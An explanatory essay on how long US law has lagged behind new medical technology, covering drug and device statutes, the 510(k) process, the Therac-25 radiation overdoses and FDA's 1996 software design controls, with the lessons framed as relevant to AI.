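# The lag between new medical technology and enforceable safety rules, and what it predicts for AI

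## What counts as an enforceable safety rule, and how is the lag measured?

Medical technology law governs how companies make, and clinicians use, the drugs, devices and software that treat patients. In the United States it rests on state licensing of doctors, which is well over a century old, and on federal approval and surveillance of products, which dates from 1938 for drugs and 1976 for devices (Terry, *Of Regulating Healthcare AI and Robots*, 2019). Hospitals often adopt a new technology before lawmakers have written anything about it. The lag is the number of years between wide use of a tool and the day someone could face a penalty for building or running it unsafely. This definition applies to software in medical devices, electronic health records (which hold patients' records and through which clinicians order drugs and tests), clinical decision support (software that gives a clinician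 warnings or recommendations about a particular patient) and telehealth. The lag in these cases is relevant to artificial intelligence, which hospitals are adopting while lawmakers still argue over what to require of it.

Measuring the lag requires two dates, both open to dispute. The later date depends on what counts as an enforceable safety rule. Here, it means a legal requirement meant to prevent harm to patients, whose breach can bring a penalty, a recall, loss of payment or loss of market access. A professional society's advice doesn't count because a doctor who ignores it faces none of these consequences. A billing code doesn't count either, however heavy the fine, because it protects the payer's money. Privacy law is a borderline case because it carries real penalties but mainly protects patients' information and only indirectly their bodies.

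### The bodies that make and enforce the rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews and polices drugs and medical devices, including some software. It regulates products rather than the practice of medicine, so it can stop a company from selling a surgical robot but does not decide which surgeons may use one. That falls to state medical boards, which license and discipline doctors. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal programme that certifies health record software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, and almost every American hospital depends on its payments. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) polices controlled substances such as opioids and stimulants. Doctors need its registration to prescribe them, which has, largely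 unintentionally, made it a regulator of telehealth.

Courts award damages to injured patients, mostly under state law, and decide whether an agency has stayed within the powers that Congress gave it. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and in *Jarkesy*, the same year, it limited the fines that an agency can impose without a jury. According to *Wulferic, LLC v. FDA*, a case commentary from the Food and Drug Law Institute, many observers see the two decisions as curbs on agencies. A court may therefore strike down a rule that looked binding when the agency issued it.

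### The ladder from advice to law

Voluntary standards, the least binding kind of safety rule, are technical specifications that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) draft by consensus. Under FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), a manufacturer can legally ignore a standard and show that its device is safe in some other way, unless a regulation has incorporated the standard and so made it law. However, a company that falsely declares conformity with a standard that FDA recognises commits a prohibited act, even if its use of the standard was voluntary.

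Guidance, the next level up, is a regulator's published interpretation of the law. Under FDA's regulation *Good guidance practices* (2019), guidance binds neither the public nor the agency. Each document must carry a prominent notice of this, and may use "shall" or "must" only to describe a duty that already exists in a statute or regulation. A company can take a different approach without penalty if it satisfies the underlying law. But FDA staff may depart from guidance only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement, which gives companies a strong motive to follow it.

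Commentators disagree about how free that choice is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), some believe that agencies treat their guidance as binding and so avoid the public comment that a real rule requires. Others think the pressure comes from the relationship between regulator and regulated, even when the agency acts in good faith. A third group has presented empirical research disputing that agencies use guidance to avoid scrutiny. Judges look at a document's effect as well as its label. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to review an Environmental Protection Agency document on mining permits because it did not require anyone to do anything. The court did review another of the agency's documents, on air pollution monitoring, despite the standard disclaimer, because state authorities had to act on it.

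Guidance can also loosen a rule. With enforcement discretion, a regulator announces that it will not enforce a requirement that still legally applies. The regulator can change its mind, but until then a company faces little risk of enforcement if it doesn't comply. Anyone dating a rule's arrival has to check whether it came with such an announcement.

A hospital that declines to meet a payment condition breaks no law but gets less money, or none. Terry argues that in the United States, perhaps more than anywhere else, the use of a technology depends as much on whether insurers will pay for it as on direct regulation. The classic example, according to Terry, is telehealth, which began to show potential for growth once Medicare agreed to pay for monitoring patients at home. Private insurers often follow Medicare, which multiplies the effect. A payment condition counts as an enforceable safety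 rule only if its purpose is to protect patients, and many have no such purpose.

Federal certification is voluntary for developers of health record software, but Medicare payment rules make it enforceable in practice. Medicare pays hospitals and doctors less if they don't use certified software, so a developer without a certificate has trouble finding customers.

A final rule is a regulation that a US agency adopts, and it has the force of law from its effective date. The agency normally publishes a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, takes public comments, and then publishes the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. For medical devices, the penalties come from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2014) explains that the Act bans two basic things,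 adulteration and misbranding, which roughly mean selling a product that is badly made or has false or inadequate labelling. The enforcement chapter of FDA's *Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* provides for court injunctions, seizure of goods, civil fines and criminal prosecution.

FDA can also order a manufacturer to recall a dangerous device if the company will not do so itself. Most recalls are voluntary, and Medtech Insight's *FDA's Present Authority To Require Post-Market Corrective Action* describes the power to order one as rarely used. Criminal prosecutions also occur. *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026), from the American law firm Ropes & Gray, counts several cases against individuals over medical devices in 2025.

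Statutes are the highest level of rule. Congress can impose a duty itself, or it can authorise or instruct an agency to write one, in which case nobody can break the rule until the agency issues it. Congress can also remove a product from device regulation, as it did in 2016 when it excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device.

The same text can be voluntary at first and become binding later. ISO 13485, an international standard for how device makers manage quality, was for years voluntary for American manufacturers. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) wrote it into federal law with effect from 2 February 2026, and FDA's inspectors have examined factories against it since then. American device makers already had to meet FDA's own binding quality requirements, so a historian who looked only at the standard would wrongly date enforceable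 rules to 2026.

### Six dates

Even a single rule can have several arrival dates. The Office of the Federal Register's *Document Drafting Handbook* (2018) defines a rule's effective date as the day the government amends the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force. Agencies separately list compliance dates, when regulated parties must start meeting a requirement. The two can be years apart. For instance, FDA's *Uniform Compliance Date for Food Labeling Regulations* (2024) gave food companies until 1 January 2028 to meet any labelling rule the agency published in 2025 or 2026, to reduce the cost of changing labels.

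Sometimes the agency delays the effective date itself. FDA published its first quality rule for device makers in July 1978 and put it into force five months later. The 1996 revision took effect about eight months after publication. RAPS's *FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2-year transition* reported that manufacturers had from February 2024 to February 2026 to switch to ISO 13485.

Six dates cover the history of most technologies. The table gives them for a bedside program that calculates drug doses. Both the program and the rule are invented.

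| Date | What it marks | Invented dosing program |
|---|---|---|
| First clinical use | A clinician first uses the technology on patients | 2000 |
| First documented harm | Someone publishes or reports a well-documented injury | 2005 |
| Wide use | Half of the relevant providers use it | 2012 |
| Adoption of the rule | Congress passes the statute, or an agency issues the final rule | 2014 |
| Compliance date | Regulated parties must obey | 2016 |
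| First penalty | A regulator or court first punishes a breach | 2019 |

The adoption lag is the number of years from wide use to the compliance date of the first enforceable safety rule written for the technology. The dosing program reached wide use in 2012 and the compliance date was 2016, so its adoption lag is 4 years. The harm lag runs from the first well-documented patient harm, in this case in 2005, to the same compliance date, which gives 11 years. Counting from first clinical use gives 16. A manufacturers' association would presumably quote the 4 and a patients' group the 16, and both figures would be correct. Changing the end point as well widens the range, from 2 years (wide use to final rule) to 19 years (first clinical use to first penalty).

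Wide use is a better starting date than first clinical use, which may be one doctor's experiment, at a time when few patients face any risk and a regulator has almost nothing to study. Once a technology is in wide use, a defect could hurt people across the country. The threshold of half is a convention, and the date it gives depends on which providers are counted, since hospitals and small practices may buy the same software years apart. The compliance date is a better end date than the first penalty because it is the first day on which breaking the rule carries a risk. The first penalty comes later, and its timing depends on how actively the regulator looks for violations. Terry cites a 2018 Associated Press study which found that FDA's safety warning letters had fallen by 80 per cent while its annual approvals of new devices had tripled. A drop like that could delay a first penalty by years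 with no change in the law.

The harm date is the least reliable of the six because it records when somebody noticed the harm, not when it began. Suppose the invented program injured patients from 2005, but nobody traced an injury to the software until 2010. The measured harm lag would be 6 years instead of 11, so worse reporting would make the record look better. Software is prone to this problem because a wrong dose looks like a clinician's mistake in the patient's chart.

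A lag can also be negative. If the dosing program had not reached half of hospitals until 2018, two years after the compliance date, its adoption lag would be minus 2 years. That might mean that lawmakers planned ahead or that the rule slowed adoption, and one cannot tell which from the number alone.

Some technologies still have no rule. If FDA had never issued the invented rule of 2014, an observer in December 2026 would know only that the adoption lag exceeded 14 years. Statisticians call this a censored case. Leaving such cases out of an average makes lawmakers look faster than they are, because the average then includes only the technologies they eventually acted on. Recording the lag as exactly 14 years also understates it. It is safer to report the lag as "more than 14 years" and to compare medians, which stay meaningful as long as the censored cases are a minority and have already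 lasted longer than the median.

### Why "no rules" is rarely accurate

General law would still have applied to the hypothetical program throughout those years. *Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (McNair and Price, 2022) lists the general duties that apply to medical AI even when no rule has been written for it. A doctor or hospital whose care falls below the accepted standard can face a malpractice suit. A developer can face a product liability claim for a defective design or for failing to warn of a danger. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can act against false claims about what software does.

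*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), which Terry recounts, illustrates such duties. A surgeon with long experience in open prostate surgery had performed only two robotic operations, both supervised. The third was unsupervised, and the patient suffered injuries and later died. Witnesses at trial disagreed about how much training a surgeon should have before operating alone with the robot. The Supreme Court of Washington nevertheless held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital, as well as the surgeon, about the robot's risks.

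However, general duties differ from a safety rule in ways that matter to patients. Courts apply these duties after an injury, case by case and state by state, so a developer cannot look up in advance what it must do. The patient has to prove what caused the harm, and McNair and Price expect opaque software to make that harder. The law is also unsettled on whether software on its own is a "product" under strict liability, which makes a maker pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. Whether liability can stand in for regulation is a separate question. The adoption lag counts years without a rule written for the technology, so a long lag does not imply that the technology's makers were free to do as they liked.

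A strict new federal rule can remove an older duty, because injured patients may lose a state-law claim when the rule takes effect. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) generally shields a manufacturer from state lawsuits over a device's design or manufacture if the device has passed FDA's full premarket approval, the most demanding review before sale. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) allows most such suits if FDA has only cleared the device as equivalent to one already on sale. McNair and Price expect most medical AI to reach the market that way.

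The 1976 device law is the hardest case to classify. It defines a device by its purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease, and Terry notes that this covers everything from a tongue depressor to a surgical robot. The law therefore applied to much software that did not yet exist. The lag for software is negative if this law counts as its first safety rule, but long and positive if the first rule has to mention software by name.

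## How did drugs and devices get binding safety rules before software?

President Kennedy proposed a law on medical devices in May 1962, but Congress didn't pass one until 1976. It moved much faster on drugs, passing laws in 1938 and 1962, each within a year of a disaster. These three laws and a 1968 law on radiation provide a baseline for the software cases and a test of the common belief that disaster brings regulation quickly. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 Act, says scholars commonly hold that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. All four laws followed harm of some kind, but how soon depended largely on how much Congress had already drafted.

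### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, FDA could pursue adulterated or mislabelled medicines once they were on sale, but nobody had to test a drug for safety before selling it. Senator Royal Copeland, a physician, introduced a bill to replace the Act on 12 June 1933. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers describes the next five years as a campaign of attrition. Makers of proprietary medicines fought FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising, and apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, wanted courts to have the power to overrule limits on residues. The public hardly noticed the bill, and the *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The Senate passed a version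 in March 1937, but the House took no action on it that year.

In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the first of 633 shipments went out in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa that patients were dying. The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the product, and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

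Those six gallons killed about 100 people. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, reported at least 73 deaths and perhaps over 90, while The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children. The FDA could seize the stock only because the name "elixir" was false, since an elixir should contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act.

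Copeland's bill might not have prevented the deaths. It would have let FDA seize the drug as dangerous, but Cavers notes that no version of it required manufacturers to get clearance before selling a drug. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman proposed that requirement only after the disaster. The Senate passed Copeland's proposal without debate, and the House added Chapman's to the general bill, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938.

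Accounts differ on how much the disaster contributed to the law. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, credits the public outcry with reshaping the drug provisions and pushing the bill through Congress. Cavers, who helped draft the original bill and admits to bias, thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. Only the premarket requirement clearly came from the deaths. Even after the deaths, the apple growers kept the bill in dispute until June. Earlier injuries had not been enough to get it passed. After the Elixir deaths, FDA commissioner Walter Campbell pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years.

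### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The next drug law began with a complaint about prices. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes a 1958 Federal Trade Commission report on the making and pricing of antibiotics. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings the following year, believing that patients paid too much for drugs and that extravagant advertising misled them. He then introduced a bill on labelling and marketing.

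Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Its maker withdrew it there in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of cases worldwide at more than 10,000. The drug never reached the American market, because the 1938 Act let FDA demand evidence of safety before sale and its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it. But a company could start selling a drug if FDA did not object within 60 days, and about 20,000 Americans still took thalidomide in what the encyclopedia calls an unregulated clinical trial.

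Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments on 10 October 1962. They required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and economists have argued about the costs of that requirement since. Requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. FDA's *Part III*, a later chapter of the same history, traces the law largely to Kefauver's hearings but also says the thalidomide near-disaster compelled its passage. Both can be true if the hearings explain much of the law's content and thalidomide explains its timing.

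The thalidomide disaster delayed the regulation of devices. Kennedy's May 1962 proposal would have applied the approval system for new drugs to medical devices. The Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010) reports the recollections of Peter Barton Hutt, FDA's chief counsel from 1971 to 1975. He recalled that Congress concentrated on the drug bill because it needed to respond to thalidomide, and said it would deal with devices the following year.

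### X-rays and the 1968 Act

Doctors began using X-rays within months of their discovery in November 1895, and injuries soon followed. Clarence Dally, an assistant to Thomas Edison, died in 1904 after years of exposure in the laboratory. But Congress passed no general law on the safety of X-ray machines until the Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act of October 1968. The immediate cause was General Electric's disclosure in 1967 that some of its colour televisions gave off too much radiation.

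The Act provided for performance standards for electronic products that emit radiation, including medical X-ray machines. The standard for diagnostic X-ray equipment applied to machines made from August 1974. The delay from the discovery of X-rays to that compliance date was almost 79 years.

### The Dalkon Shield and the 1976 Amendments

Since 1938 FDA had been able to act against fraudulent or mislabelled devices, but it could not demand evidence before they went on sale. Every president from 1962 to 1969 endorsed a device law, but no bill came close to passing. In 1970, one professional in FDA's drug bureau still handled all questions about devices.

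In 1969 the Supreme Court held that a laboratory disc for testing antibiotics, which never touches a patient, was legally a "drug", reasoning that FDA lacked adequate powers over devices. FDA could now put devices through drug approval unless Congress passed something better. That October, President Nixon asked Congress for minimum standards for devices, and the health department appointed a committee under Theodore Cooper, who directed the national heart institute. The committee estimated that devices had caused 10,000 injuries over ten years, including 731 deaths, according to *The FDA*, a book chapter on the agency. Most of the problems involved artificial heart valves, pacemakers and intrauterine contraceptives. In September 1970 the committee recommended sorting devices into three classes by how much control each needed.

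The committee had counted about seven times as many deaths as the Elixir caused, but they were spread over a decade and many products. Congress took another five years and eight months to pass a law. The House and Senate tried different approaches to the thousands of devices already on sale, and the Senate passed a bill twice. Meanwhile, Hutt and two FDA commissioners had the agency list some 8,000 devices and set up panels to classify them. They had no legal authority to do this, and Hutt told the Institute of Medicine that they wanted the House to notice.

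The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, went on sale in 1971, and about two million American women used it. It caused serious pelvic infections, some of them fatal, and its maker suspended American sales in June 1974. At a Senate hearing in January 1975, every witness, including FDA's commissioner, testified that many of the deaths had been preventable. The Medical Device Amendments became law on 28 May 1976. Tarver (2026), the head of FDA's device centre, recalls in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* that concern about the Shield spurred interest in legislation. But the law's three-class design was already more than four years old at the time of the hearing.

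### How quickly did each law follow?

Each interval in the table runs from first use to the date of the law, because wide use is hard to date for most of these products and compliance dates varied from product to product.

| Case | First use or sale | Disaster | Law | First use to law | Disaster to law | Drafted before the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | September 1937 | October 1937 | June 1938 | Under 10 months | 8½ months | General bill from 1933, without premarket clearance |
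| Thalidomide | 1957 (West Germany) | November 1961 | October 1962 | 5 years | 10½ months | Kefauver's bill, after hearings from 1959 |
| X-rays | 1895 | 1904 (Dally's death) or 1967 (televisions) | October 1968 | Almost 73 years | 64 years or about 17 months | Unclear |
| Dalkon Shield | 1971 | June 1974 | May 1976 | 5 years | 23 months | Device bills from 1962, three-class design from 1970 |

The short intervals from first use make Congress look faster than it was. The Elixir was on sale for only a few weeks before the deaths began, but companies had been legally selling untested medicines for decades. Likewise, heart valves and pacemakers were injuring patients years before the Dalkon Shield went on sale.

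How long Congress took to act after each disaster fits the idea that a bill had to be ready. It acted within 11 months in 1938 and 1962, when it had already spent years on the subject. In 1970 it had the Cooper Committee's recommendations but no agreed text, and it took almost six years. After the Dalkon Shield, when most of the drafting was already done, it took less than two years. Having a text was not sufficient, though. Kennedy's device bill gave FDA and industry at most 30 months to get every existing device approved, and Hutt considered it unworkable. The 1968 law fits less clearly. It came 17 months after the television scare, which is fairly quick, but it isn't clear that a bill was ready.

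The Elixir case also shows that a disaster can quickly produce a new legal requirement. Premarket clearance went from first draft to law in well under a year, but it was a single provision that Congress could attach to a bill already close to passage.

These four cases support only a modest conclusion, because there are so few and all of them ended in a law. Anyone who starts with statutes and looks back for a disaster will probably find one. That method would miss dinitrophenol, which blinded and killed people while a suitable bill was before Congress.

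### What the 1976 Act created

The 1976 Act sorts devices into three classes by risk, which Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes in *Medical Devices* (2009). Class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors, which only have to meet general requirements such as good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, such as powered bone drills, may also have to meet special controls, such as a patient registry. Class III includes devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves.

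A new class III device normally needs premarket approval. The manufacturer must give FDA evidence, usually including clinical data, that provides reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. FDA also inspects the factory.

Most other devices that need review go through a lighter process named after section 510(k) of the food and drug law. The manufacturer notifies FDA 90 days before it plans to start selling and argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. An FDA reviewer checks that both have the same intended use. If the technology is also the same, descriptions or performance data must show that the devices are equivalent. If it differs, the reviewer decides whether the differences raise new types of questions about safety or effectiveness. If they do, the device fails. Otherwise, it can pass if the data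 show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an even older product. GAO noted that a device submitted in 2008 could be compared with the twentieth version of something sold before 1976. The 510(k) route usually requires no clinical data, which makes it much cheaper. In 2005, FDA spent an average of about $18,200 on a 510(k) review and about $870,000 on a premarket approval review. Manufacturers' associations told GAO that the process was rigorous and flexible, but consumer advocates questioned its use for high-risk devices and new technology.

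Hutt's account suggests that the drafters wrote 510(k) as a reporting duty rather than a safety review, so that FDA would know what was on the market and could classify it. Until Congress changed the law in 1990, a manufacturer simply sent in its report and put the product on sale.

### The devices already on sale in 1976

Congress intended every class III device to go through premarket approval eventually. Device types already on sale in 1976, and new products equivalent to them, could use the 510(k) route until FDA either required premarket approval applications or moved the type to a lower class. The Act gave FDA no deadline for doing either. Earlier laws had shown the risk of setting one. For example, food manufacturers had three years from 1958 to get existing additives approved, and Congress had to extend the period twice.

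According to FDA's *515 Program Initiative*, more than 170 class III types began under this temporary arrangement. In 1990 Congress ordered FDA to decide by December 1995 which of the remaining types belonged in class III, and then to schedule full reviews of those types. FDA's 1994 plan covered 117 types, including 15 it judged to pose an unreasonably high risk to public health. When GAO checked in October 2008, 19 of the 117 could still use the 510(k) route, including four of the 15 high-risk types.

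Manufacturers used the exemption regularly. In the five fiscal years to 2007, FDA cleared 228 class III submissions through 510(k) and granted 170 original premarket approvals. About two-thirds of the 228 were for device types listed in FDA's database as implantable, life-sustaining or of significant risk. Twenty were for metal-on-metal hip joints, which belonged to the group that FDA had singled out in 1994. GAO recommended that FDA finish the job quickly. FDA agreed but gave no date, citing limited resources and competing priorities.

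FDA began a new effort in 2009, with 26 device regulations still awaiting a decision. In 2012 Congress replaced formal rulemaking for these devices with administrative orders, which still required an expert panel and public comment. FDA's *515 Project Status* lists ten types that stayed in class III, ten that moved to a lower class, and six that were split by use or technology. FDA therefore judged that many of the devices that had escaped full review did not need it. It decided that others did, including automated external defibrillators, which it kept in class III in 2015, and metal-on-metal hips, for which it called for full applications in 2016, 40 years after the Act. The last decision, in 2019, concerned devices that stimulate the brain with a weak electric current through the scalp.

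## How long did software in medical devices go without its own safety rules?

The 1976 device law covered computer-controlled machines but gave companies no instructions about software. According to Stern (2022), in *The Regulation of Medical AI*, American device law had no provisions for software-driven products for its first several decades. That is a fair description of the rules on getting a product to market, but the rules on how companies design their products covered software sooner, in June 1997. By then, software errors had contributed to several deaths.

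### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, released the Therac-25 in late 1982. The machine treated cancer, using an electron beam for shallow tumours and X-rays for deeper ones. Hospitals installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, FDA memos and company letters. They had no direct information about how AECL managed its software development, so they inferred most of it.

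To produce X-rays, the machine fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. The beam hit a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out and greatly weakened the resulting X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread the weaker beam to a safe concentration. A turntable held all this equipment and rotated the right parts into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

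Machines of this type traditionally had interlocks, electrical or mechanical safeguards that block the beam when the equipment is out of position. AECL replaced many of them with software checks. One programmer had written the code over several years, starting from an older machine's program. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

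A normal single treatment is around 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation used at the time.

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist it was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Blamed a faulty switch |
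| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Survived with scarring and minor disability | Wrote that the machine could not have caused it |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysed; died five months later | Suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault with the hospital's help |
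| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April | Found a second software error |

In both Tyler accidents the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The program ran several tasks at once in shared memory. One task had already read the "x" and was setting up the machine for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. Because of a coding error, it checked for corrections only at the start of that period. Another task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. If the operator finished editing within the eight seconds, the machine produced the X-ray beam with the turntable set for electrons. This operator had become fast enough with practice to do that. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks run.

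After the first of these overdoses, the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the beam was so intense that it had saturated the detectors. The machine had only paused, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after its frequent harmless faults. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

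The 1987 overdose came from a different error. While the operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and any value other than zero triggered a check of the turntable. The counter could not go higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The overdose happened because the operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment.

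AECL's older Therac-20 contained the Tyler error too. At the University of Chicago, new students kept blowing its fuses by editing treatments in unusual ways, but separate hardware circuits stopped the beam and no patient was injured. This is close to a controlled comparison, and it supports Leveson and Turner's view that the particular coding errors mattered less than the decision to rely on software for safety.

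AECL's statements to hospitals made the cause harder to find. After the Hamilton accident, AECL could not reproduce the suspected switch failure, but it modified the machines anyway and announced that they were safer by at least five orders of magnitude. The physicist at Yakima later gave that figure as a reason for not suspecting an overdose. In February 1986 AECL told Yakima that apparently no other patient had suffered similar damage. A month later, according to Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, it said that it knew of no overdoses. AECL had known about the Hamilton accident since the previous summer. Hager eventually found the cause by working with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast the typing had to be.

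### What FDA and Canada's regulator could do

The Therac-25 had entered the American market through the less demanding 510(k) route. FDA first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department, and apparently learned about the Georgia injury only after those accidents. Manufacturers and importers had to report serious injuries, but hospitals did not. GAO later estimated that FDA heard about fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

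FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986, three weeks after the second Tyler accident, under the 1968 radiation law passed after the scare over colour televisions. The declaration required AECL to notify its customers and submit a repair plan for approval. AECL had already written to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape the switch open. FDA found that letter inadequate because it did not describe the defect or the danger.

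The machines stayed in use while FDA and AECL exchanged drafts of the plan. In July 1986 FDA asked for a documented test plan for the software, and in September AECL replied that no single plan existed. The second Yakima overdose followed in January 1987. AECL's quality manager reportedly said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it, but nobody had installed them yet. In February FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine, and AECL did so. FDA could have gone to court for a seizure or an injunction, but only in 1990 did Congress give it the power to order an immediate end to a device's use. AECL's fifth and final plan, in July 1987, added a hardware circuit to cut off the beam and an independent sensor on the turntable.

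Canada passed its own law on radiation-emitting devices in 1971. In November 1985 its regulator wrote to AECL, telling it to make dose faults stop treatment completely and asking for an independent check on the turntable. AECL cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three but did not add the independent check. Four of the six overdoses came after that letter. A Canadian official later said that AECL would eventually have had to comply. A binding law therefore did not guarantee protection when the regulator enforced it by letter.

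Leveson and Turner considered the FDA's response impressive for an agency with little experience of computerised devices. They also gave much of the credit to the machine's users, who found the problems and pressed AECL to fix them.

### What the 1990 Act required

President George H. W. Bush signed the Safe Medical Devices Act on 28 November 1990. According to *Safe Medical Devices Act* (1993), a guide for hospital managers, the law grew out of concern in Congress that the FDA learned about injuries too slowly and that dangerous devices stayed in hospitals too long.

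Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient centres now had ten working days to tell FDA and the manufacturer about a death that a device had probably helped to cause. Companies had to report any repair or withdrawal they carried out to reduce a health risk. If a device was reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm, FDA could order the company to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The company could get a hearing within ten days, after which FDA could order a recall. Stern adds that the Act let FDA impose civil penalties.

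The reporting duty would have been of limited help in the Georgia case. If a hospital knew who made the device, it had to report a serious injury only to the manufacturer and send FDA a summary twice a year. The first report would have gone to AECL, which had already told the hospital's physicist that the accident could not have happened. The duty also began only once the hospital had reason to suspect the device, and the patient's doctors at first attributed her burns to her disease or a normal reaction to treatment.

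None of these duties was specific to software. The 1990 Act contributed most to software safety by letting FDA add controls on design, though it did not impose them itself. The quality rules of 1978 had covered how companies manufactured, packed, stored and installed devices, but not how they designed them. This was a serious gap for software, since copying a program is easy and almost all the mistakes occur in writing it.

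### Design controls

FDA announced in June 1990, five months before the Act, that it intended to revise its quality rules. It published a proposal in November 1993, received comments from about 280 people and groups, and issued a second draft in 1995. FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) appeared on 7 October 1996 and took effect on 1 June 1997. Because companies had asked for more time to prepare for the design requirements, FDA promised not to penalise breaches of them until June 1998, as long as a company was taking reasonable steps to comply.

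FDA's *Quality System Regulation* (1998), the text as codified, sets out the design process in stages:

1. The company plans the work and assigns responsibility for it.
2. It writes down what the device must do for patients and users (the design inputs), and then the specifications that result (the design outputs).
3. It holds formal reviews, each including someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review.
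4. It verifies that the specifications meet the original requirements.
5. It validates the device by testing production units in real or simulated use, to confirm that they meet users' needs.
6. It checks any later design change before putting it into effect.

The company must document each stage and keep the results. If it fails to comply, the device is legally adulterated, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

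The section on design controls requires validation to include "software validation and risk analysis, where appropriate". This qualification is weaker than it sounds, because a company that skips a step as inappropriate must document its justification. FDA also told commenters that software in a finished device always needs validation. Most devices in class I, the lowest-risk class, are exempt from design controls, but the section covers any that are automated with software.

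FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) explains that design controls apply to software developed after 1 June 1997 and to all changes to existing software. A program finished before that date and never changed could therefore stay on the market without going through design controls.

The 1996 rule would have required AECL to have written specifications and test records for the Therac-25, which FDA's reviewers struggled to get from the company in 1986. It would also have required someone besides the programmer to review the design. It is uncertain whether these steps would have exposed the errors. Ed Miller, who directed FDA's division for enforcing device standards, wrote in 1987 that testing was unlikely to find every fault that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. The machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. Miller concluded that designers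 must prevent catastrophe when software fails. Risk analysis might have led AECL to the same conclusion, but the rule did not require interlocks. It let companies reduce an unacceptable risk by any appropriate means, such as redesign or warnings.

### What FDA learned from recalls

In explaining the background to the 1996 rule, FDA cited the 1990 Act, the benefits of matching international standards, and studies of recalls. It did not mention the Therac-25, which might seem the obvious reason for the rule. The recall studies are the triggering event in the sense that FDA gave them as a reason.

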